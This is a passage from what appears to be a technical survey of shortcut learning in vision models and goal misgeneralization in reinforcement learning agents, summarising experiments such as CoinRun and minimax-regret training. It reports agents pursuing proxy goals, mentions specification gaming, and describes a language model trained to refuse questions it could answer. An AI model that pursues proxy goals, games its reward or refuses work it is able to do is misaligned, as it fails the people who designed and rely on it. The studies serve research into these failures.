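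To check each suspected shortcut, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the shortcut if it lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models, which left 124 kinds of shortcut. Each has one original photograph and ten synthetic images that contain the shortcut, for a total of 1,364 questions.

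Ten images per condition is a small sample. If a model got half the images right whether or not the shortcut was present, a difference of 30 points would appear by chance about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show it about 35% of the time. Of the 194 cases, 64% passed, so chance cannot explain most of them, but some of the 124 shortcuts that passed may have little real effect.

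The best of 15 models scored 35.0% on the original photographs, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. On the synthetic images with shortcuts, the best score was 50.5%.

The test includes only photographs on which GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, which lowers the scores, most of all for GPT-4o. It scored 17.3% on a new attempt only because its answers vary. Other models' scores fall to the extent that they share its mistakes, whether because they use the same shortcut or because a question is ambiguous. The 124 photographs represent about 0.2% of the original questions, so the 35.0% figure does not estimate how often shortcuts mislead these models in ordinary use. The figure is also out of date as a measure of the state of the art, since the newest models tested, o3 and o4-mini, appeared in April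 2025.

The fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on whether lessons from synthetic data transfer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on some kinds of shortcut, then tested the models on real photographs containing other kinds.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
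| Real photographs with shortcuts | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with shortcuts | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on synthetic images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on real photographs containing shortcuts it had not trained on. Each test had only about 25 photographs, but the gain appeared in both models and was far larger than the variation between five random splits. Training on synthetic images worked better than training on real ones, partly because there were ten times as many synthetic images.

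What the models learned is less clear. In every training example with a shortcut, the answer the shortcut suggests is wrong, so a model could do well on the new photographs by learning to avoid the most obvious answer. This would also explain why accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions and lost accuracy when they stopped. The shortcut-free synthetic images could help separate these explanations, because a model that had only learned to avoid obvious answers should do worse on them too.

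## Does large-scale pretraining reduce reliance on shortcuts in vision models?

Pretrained networks have used the core cue more than networks that weren't pretrained on most of the datasets tested so far. But better pretraining usually increases model size (the number of weights), data size (the number of pretraining images) and data quality (which depends on how people selected those images) all at once, and these may have different effects.

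### Larger networks and rare groups

Early evidence suggested that larger models could rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds, reweighting the loss so that every group counted equally regardless of its size. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they trained classifiers of different sizes on features from a frozen pretrained ResNet-18. A fairly small classifier had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while those large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%.

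Under standard training, worst-group results were poor at every model size, so larger models did not create the reliance on the shortcut. They did, however, cancel the benefit of reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. They analyse a linear classifier whose inputs are a core cue, a shortcut and a very large number of random noise values. With enough noise values, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other. The classifier can then fit a single example through its noise without affecting the rest. Training tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the data, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of counterexamples and $\sigma^2$ the size of the noise. A classifier that ignores the core cue can manage with

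$$\lVert w\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},$$

while one that ignores the shortcut needs at least

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2},$$

where the $\gamma$s are constants. The second bound grows with the whole dataset because the theory assumes a noisy core cue, which misleads on a fixed share of all examples. Reweighting doesn't help, because once a classifier can fit everything, the smallest weights that do so are the same however much each example counts.

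Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, 50 of them counterexamples to the shortcut, and the network always detects the shortcut correctly. If it misreads the core cue in 20% of images, it must memorise 200 images to rely on the core cue, but only 50 to rely on the shortcut. If better features cut the misreadings to 2%, relying on the core cue requires memorising only 20 images, fewer than the shortcut does. This count is rough because overruling a strong shortcut takes more weight than correcting an ambiguous case, but it suggests that pretraining could reverse the effect of model size.

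An experiment that discarded images supports the explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the data, but a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. Larger networks now did better on the worst group, as expected if the discarded images had made the core cue harder to use.

### Model size and data size in pretrained networks

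Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the depth and width of several kinds of network under standard training. Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made no significant difference on two CelebA tasks. Networks trained from random weights got neither better nor worse with size.

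These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because increasing model size had done harm under reweighting. They also do not show whether extra parameters help on their own, since a larger pretrained network usually has better features too, which would make the core cue easier to use.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, varied model size and data size separately. They took transformers and convolutional networks pretrained on either ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) and fine-tuned them on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

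| Network | Weights (millions) | Pretrained on 1.3 million images | Pretrained on 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, 101 layers | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers, three times as wide | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |

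More pretraining data helped every network. Increasing network size helped consistently only with the larger dataset, where the gain from the smallest network to the largest was 17.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for convolutional networks. The ranking of the two designs also reversed, so neither is more robust in general.

Larger pretraining datasets may help partly because they contain more relevant images. Izmailov and colleagues noted that the larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. The two sets of transformers were also pretrained with different image augmentation. Ghosal and colleagues found that even the better transformers made many errors when counterexamples were very scarce.

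### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

Sarridis and colleagues' zero-shot comparison, published in July 2026, also covers data size and quality. Its 194 vision-language models came from 16 families, had 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images. The table gives rank correlations with overall accuracy on ImageNet and with worst-group accuracy on the other two datasets.

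| Property of the model | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The UrbanCars result for model size depends somewhat on how the text prompts are worded. With a broader set of 80 prompts, the result was 0.19, still well below the 0.49 for data size.

Larger models in this collection were often also trained on more or better data, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. But its worst-group accuracy was lower than the smaller model's by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

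The average fall of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that increasing model size reduces accuracy. Accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, with changes ranging from a gain of 35 points to a loss of 48. The standard deviation of these changes, calculated from the published scores, is about 24 points, so the average fall could easily be due to chance. The comparisons support the narrower conclusion that larger models were not reliably more accurate.

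The results for separate groups within UrbanCars hint at why. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but at only 0.16 when both were misleading. The correlations for data size were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models may be better at using the whole scene, which helps only when the scene matches the car.

The effects of data size and quality are clearer in averages for individual pretraining datasets. CommonPool is an unfiltered collection of web images, and DataComp is a filtered subset of it.

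| Pretraining data | Examples | Selection | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 13 million | Unfiltered | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool | 128 million | Unfiltered | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool | 1 billion | Unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | Unfiltered | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp | 1 billion | Filtered | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl | 2.5 billion | Unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |
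| DFN | 2 billion | Filtered | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DFNDR | 2 billion | Filtered, then reinforced | 78.0% | 78.7% |

The 25-point gain that Sarridis and colleagues attribute to curation is the difference on UrbanCars between DFNDR and CommonCrawl. Other results suggest that filtering accounts for only part of the gain. DFN is also filtered and is similar in size to DFNDR, but its models scored 16 points lower. DFNDR adds a step called dataset reinforcement, and the averages cover different networks. In the most direct comparison, between CommonPool and DataComp at a billion examples, filtering raised the CelebA score by 28 points but left the UrbanCars score unchanged.

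CommonPool models improved greatly on UrbanCars as their training data grew to 1 billion examples, but not between 1 billion and 12.8 billion. Models trained on only 13 million examples scored 3.8% on ImageNet, so they probably failed on UrbanCars because they could not recognise much at all. Some of the overall correlation with data size must come from such weak models.

Other tests of CLIP, the best-known family of these models, give mixed results. In *From What to How* (2025), larger versions were consistently better at distinguishing images of a class from images that contained the class's shortcuts but not the class itself. But in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs was more sensitive to backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset than CLIPpy, a related model trained on 12 million. CLIP recognised 88.3% of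 waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land.

Factors other than the background may also lower zero-shot scores in unusual settings. The CounterAnimals dataset contains natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for some CLIP models, removing the background barely changed the gap in scores between the two groups, which was about 6 or 10 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species.

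### Different pretraining, same fine-tuning data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, isolated the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning pretrained networks and training others from random weights on the same data. They conclude that pretraining helps with unfamiliar kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

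Their theory uses logistic regression. Suppose that all the fine-tuning examples lie in a subspace $W$, so there are directions in which they never vary. Gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

$$\hat w=w^*+\operatorname{proj}_{W^{\perp}}w_{\text{init}},$$

where the fine-tuning data alone determine $w^*$, and the second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$. Pretraining therefore affects only the directions that fine-tuning leaves untouched. If all the training photographs of cats and dogs show daylight, pretraining can affect how the classifier handles night. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, the data already determine how much weight the setting gets.

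The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, but the loss has none when a classifier can separate the training data perfectly. This is the case in the memorisation theory and is common for large networks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet by tinting the images. Pretraining made transformers almost no more robust when the tint predicted the label in training but not at test time. It helped much more when the test images had tints that never appeared in training.

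This seems to conflict with the sharp fall in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without pretraining, partly because the two findings use different measures. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Suppose networks trained from scratch with 90% ordinary accuracy score 50% on shifted data, and those with 95% score 65%. A pretrained network with 95% ordinary accuracy that scores 65% on shifted data has no effective robustness, even though it beats the weaker networks by 15 points on that data. Pretraining can thus reduce errors by making a network better at the task, without giving it any special resistance to shortcuts.

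A pretrained network may therefore need very little balanced data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a more robust hair-colour classifier by fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced images than on all of CelebA.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added textures to the pretraining pictures as a shortcut and varied how often the texture matched the class. They then fine-tuned all the networks in the same way, with a texture that predicted the class very well, and tested their accuracy on pictures whose texture indicated the wrong class.

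Pretraining made a large difference on handwritten digits. After one pass through the fine-tuning data, a small convolutional network scored 63.3% if textures had matched in 25% of pretraining pictures, and 3.2% if they had always matched. The benefit was brief on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Texture matches in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
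| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can erase an advantage from pretraining, but the pretraining was small and the networks were already weak. Park and colleagues also fitted classifiers to seven fixed representations, including those of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Average accuracy on the conflicting pictures was 56.9% when textures in the training data matched at chance, 44.9% when they matched 75% of the time and 11.4% when they always matched. Even large-scale pretraining did not keep classifiers from relying on texture when the new training data had no counterexamples.

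Two results on natural images also suggest that what follows pretraining matters. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much accuracy 89 models lost on each ImageNet class when its usual shortcuts were absent. The drops had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so diverse models tended to struggle with the same classes. CLIP lost much of its robustness when it was given a final layer fitted on ImageNet. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that, on CelebA, an ImageNet-pretrained network was still less robust than a generative classifier trained from scratch. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image, so it can't do well in training by relying on a single convenient cue.

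### Biases that survive fine-tuning

If pretraining controls the directions that fine-tuning leaves untouched, it can pass on unwanted cues as well as useful ones. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and then adapted it to other datasets that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to test pictures still made the network misclassify many that it otherwise got right. The effect was strongest when they retrained only the final layer, and weaker when they fine-tuned every layer. With full fine-tuning, other network designs were less affected than ResNet-18.

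They next made the square appear at random in the new training data, so it predicted nothing. Full fine-tuning now removed the network's sensitivity to the square, but retraining only the final layer did not remove it completely, which is another limit of that method.

Reliance on a natural cue, gender, was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA, using 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. They pretrained a control network on 2,500 of each. They then adapted both networks to 10,000 new faces, half young and half old. This dataset had three versions, with only women, 80% women, or equal numbers of women and men. In every version, the network pretrained on the imbalanced data remained more sensitive to gender than the control, even after full fine-tuning.

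The linear theory would explain this for the women-only version, where the new data include no men. It does not explain the version with equal numbers, where gender varies and is unrelated to age. Fine-tuning may have stopped before it corrected the old association, or the network may have been able to fit the new faces without correcting it.

Ordinary ImageNet pretraining had similar effects even without a planted bias. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, but CIFAR-10 has neither. When Salman and colleagues laid a chain pattern or a yellow circle over CIFAR-10 test pictures, the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

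### Cues that contrastive pretraining drops

Pretraining can also fail to represent a cue in the first place. Contrastive pretraining uses no class labels. It trains an encoder to turn each image into a vector $v$ of length 1, so that two altered copies of one image get similar vectors and different images get dissimilar ones. For an image with vector $v$, a second copy with vector $v^+$ and other images with vectors $v_i^-$, the loss is

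$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{v\cdot v_i^-/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images dominate the sum.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that an encoder that ignores a given cue can reach the same minimum value of this contrastive loss as one that represents it, if there are unlimited comparison images and the cues vary evenly and independently. The loss is lowest when copies of the same image are encoded close together and different images are spread evenly apart, and one sufficiently varied cue is enough to achieve both.

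They tested this on Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen's dataset of coloured and textured shapes, and on STL-digits, which lays copies of a handwritten digit over a photograph of an object. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, with different settings, and fitted linear probes. Encoders with a lower pretraining loss represented colour and digits better, but represented the more complex cues (shape, texture and photographed objects) worse.

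The difficulty of the comparisons changed which cues the encoders represented badly. With a high temperature, they represented colour well but shape and texture badly, and a low temperature reversed this. A low temperature concentrates training on images that are hard for the encoder to tell apart because they are alike in the cues it already uses. Robinson and colleagues prove that if all the images in each comparison share a cue, the best encoder discards it. A low temperature can therefore suppress colour, even though it is the simple cue.

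Their remedy makes each comparison slightly harder by subtracting a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the similarity of the matching pair and adding it to the others. If the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9, a single non-matching pair has a similarity of 0.1, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.2, the encoder gives the right match a probability of 98.2%. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this falls to 95.3%, and the remaining gradient is about 2.6 times as large. As with spectral decoupling, an easy cue then removes less of the training signal. On Trifeature, the remedy improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best setting raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.1%. This may mean that suppression is milder in natural photographs, or that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect it.

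CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it matches images with captions. Representing an object helps the encoder match an image to a caption that names the object, so these results may not apply to CLIP.

### Small objects and strong backgrounds

ImageNet photographs usually show the object large and near the centre. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) tests how pretrained networks behave when that changes. Each image in its dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, is made by cutting the object out of a photograph, filling the hole, and pasting the object back at a chosen size, in the centre or the top right corner, on its original background or one from another image. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 and for a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on the larger ImageNet. On ordinary images they scored 80.2% and 85.9%.

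| Share of the image | Background | ResNet-50, centre | ResNet-50, corner | ConvNeXt, centre | ConvNeXt, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Original | 72.4% | 70.2% | 79.8% | 76.5% |
| 25% | Random | 55.9% | 55.6% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 6.25% | Original | 45.8% | 36.7% | 59.6% | 50.1% |
| 6.25% | Random | 11.8% | 6.8% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

For centred objects, a random background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 17 points when the object was large and 34 when it was small. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by 12 and 39 points. Object size mattered much more than position. The effect of size agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding on drawn shapes that networks rely more on cues that cover a larger area, and extends it to pretrained networks and a thousand classes.

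Shrinking an object also removes detail, so some errors occur because the object is hard to recognise. Comparing backgrounds at a fixed object size partly controls for this, but the difference in accuracy reflects both help from the original background and harm from the random one. Accuracy was even lower with backgrounds strongly associated with another class in ImageNet. When small dogs and turtles were placed in the corner of scenes such as volleyball courts, ResNet-50 scored 0% and ConvNeXt 1%.

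Better training did not reliably reduce reliance on backgrounds. Stronger image augmentation raised a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy at every object size when the object was in the corner of a random background. A transformer pretrained with CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs and fine-tuned on ImageNet beat the ResNet-50 without stronger augmentation on original backgrounds (71.3% to 65.9% for large centred objects), but the two were nearly level on random backgrounds (46.4% and 46.6%). The networks also differ in design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra data.

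Fine-tuning on images that included the harder combinations of size, position and background made a much larger difference. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned the first ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from every combination, its accuracy on small centred objects with random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. When only 20% of the fine-tuning images came from the harder combinations, accuracy on the hardest ones averaged 57.6%, and retraining the final layer on balanced data raised it only to 59.8%. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably come from how the network represents small objects, rather than from the weight its final layer gives them.

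## Do reinforcement learning agents choose goals as classifiers choose cues?

A reinforcement learning agent takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward, whereas most of the networks so far were trained to give the correct answer to each input. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent collects more reward. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward does not indicate which one the designers wanted, just as the labels in MNIST-CIFAR do not indicate whether to use the digit or the vehicle.

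### What counts as goal misgeneralization

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may stop doing anything sensible, or it may keep its skills and use them in pursuit of the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term goal misgeneralization for agents that keep their skills. On their definition, the agent must earn low reward in the new environment, and pursuit of some goal must explain its behaviour better than a fixed set of reactions does. To compare the explanations, they compute two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One averages over possible reward functions $R$, and the other over simple policies $d$, which they call devices:

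$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or device. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average.

The researchers checked this on scripted paths through a small grid. Some paths ran straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The goal explanation fit these paths better, with a negative log-probability of 14.1 against 30 for the device explanation, so they counted as goal-directed. Paths that mostly wandered at random did not, because the device explanation fit them slightly better, at 69 against 72. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so there the researchers judged the goal by watching what the agent did.

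*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the Shah and colleagues of the slab experiments) extends the definition to any learning system. It adds that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task. The system does not need an internal representation of a goal. The paper's examples include image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as one that detects snow instead of wolves.

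One of their examples shows the difference between losing a skill and misusing it. An agent in a three-dimensional world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past the obstacles and repeatedly received penalties. It kept following the bot even though it could observe the penalties.

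An agent that misgeneralizes its goal, as in this example, scores badly on a reward that correctly describes what the designers wanted. In specification gaming, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing, and the agent scores well by doing something they did not want.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

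In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often in the test. Larger percentages reduced the problem further.

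An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent collects a coin it cannot see. The agent trained with the coin always at the end did slightly better. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, reported an advantage of 3.63% for its own agent and suggested that the agent may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. When Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The agents had therefore ignored the coin almost completely, as the networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR ignored the photograph.

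Shah, Varma and colleagues also varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. This moves the coin less than placing it at random does, but it affected about two thirds of the training levels instead of 2%.

The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and made the region larger for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

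### How goals correspond to cues

These experiments have the same structure as the ones on images. The counterexamples here are levels that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls distinguishing, where an agent can pursue the proxy goal as well as possible and still lose reward under the intended goal.

| Image classifier | Agent | In CoinRun |
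|---|---|---|
| Core cue | Intended goal | Collect the coin |
| Shortcut cue | Proxy goal | Reach the right-hand end |
| Counterexample | Distinguishing level | A level with the coin elsewhere |
| Worst-group accuracy | Reward in distinguishing levels | Coins collected after the coin moves |

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals that are easier than the intended one. A proxy may depend on simpler cues, or the agent may achieve it more often and so get more frequent feedback.

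Reinforcement learning can also amplify a small initial preference between goals that earn the same reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for an agent that chooses among fixed policies, where training changes only the probability $w_i$ of each. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest reward $r^*$, and $\bar r$ is the agent's current average reward, then

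$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r).$$

The more likely policy increases its lead as long as the agent can earn more reward. Suppose an agent starts out running to the end of the level 30% of the time, heading for the coin 10% of the time and failing otherwise. If the coin is always at the end, both successful policies earn full reward. By the time the agent succeeds in 99% of attempts, it runs to the end about 95% of the time and heads for the coin about 4% of the time. A real agent also has to learn the policies themselves, so this is only part of the explanation.

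Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model that mixed two policies. One answered questions marked A and refused questions marked B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions marked A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on questions marked B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were otherwise identical. The model evidently kept the ability to answer them, but the setup is deliberately artificial.

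Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested which cues define an agent's goal. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, most of them on two different objects in turn. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. Colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. As with classifiers, which cue has more influence seems to depend on the network and the pictures.

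Brown and Young also found an effect that they compare to gradient starvation. If an agent already valued one feature of a new goal object, it learned to value the other feature much less than it otherwise would have. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the object's features until their sum reaches a target.

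Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red plus sign gives "red" and "plus" a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red cross, the agent already values it at 2 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 2 equally between the features, so "red" rises to 3 and "cross" reaches only 1. Without the earlier training, "cross" would have reached 2. The value of "plus" stays at 2, which fits another of Brown and Young's findings, that goals learned early persist. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and all the agents had the same design and played the same kind of game.

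### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a classifier, an agent affects what it observes next through its actions. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that this can create a shortcut that nobody put in the environment. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the exit of the same colour. It learns to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. Once it does this every time, it can tell from its location which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

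To test for this habit, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made agents slide from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct exit, so their rewards fell. Early in training, when an agent moves more or less at random, it often reaches the upper path after either signal. These experiences contradict the rule that location reveals the signal, but they disappear as the agent improves. Suau and colleagues contrast this with Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which the researchers put the proxy in the environment. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the agents' failure as one on unfamiliar paths through the same environment rather than in a new environment.

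An agent's success can also take it into situations it has not trained on. In one of Shah, Varma and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was useful. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

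Rewards also carry less information than labels. When a classifier gets a counterexample wrong, the label tells it the right answer. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, but nothing tells it what it should have done. Suppose that in a distinguishing level the agent heads for the coin with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and receives a reward of 1 if it does. The gradients with respect to $\eta$ for a classifier trained with cross-entropy and for an agent trained on expected reward are

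$$\frac{d\ln p}{d\eta}=1-p,\qquad \frac{dp}{d\eta}=p(1-p).$$

At $p=0.01$, the classifier's gradient is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.0099, a hundred times smaller. Confident mistakes on counterexamples therefore give an agent almost no signal, whereas they give a classifier its strongest signal, which is how Barsbey and colleagues explain the benefit of large learning rates. CoinRun may be fairly easy in this respect, because an agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident.

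Infrequent rewards can also lead an agent to pursue a proxy that matches the intended goal imperfectly. In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, opening a chest earns reward and uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

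Identifying an agent's goal is also harder than identifying a classifier's cue. An experimenter can test whether a classifier relies on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR by randomising the digit and seeing whether the output changes. But an agent that runs right might be trying to go right, reach the wall or reach the end of the level. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

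The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy from the one behind this behaviour. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and its estimates were not discernibly different when the coin was present.

Still, describing agents in terms of goals can be useful. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score based on the agent's choices between some of the pairs of objects. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents never had to choose between two goals in training, so nothing required their preferences to be this consistent.

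### Training on the levels with the most regret

Adding distinguishing levels is easy when the designers know the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether training could find such levels by itself. Their method uses regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward in a level and what the current policy gets. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with expected reward $V$, the regret is

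$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward could produce that policy.

Minimax-regret training instead aims to minimize the policy's regret on whichever mix of levels makes that regret largest. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has no regret on any mix. A policy within 0.01 of this ideal loses at most 0.01 on any mix of levels from the same set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The result for ordinary training shows only that misgeneralization is possible, not that networks will prefer the proxy.

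They tested the idea in three maze games in which the agent is a mouse. In each game, they varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0% to 10%, and also tried 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
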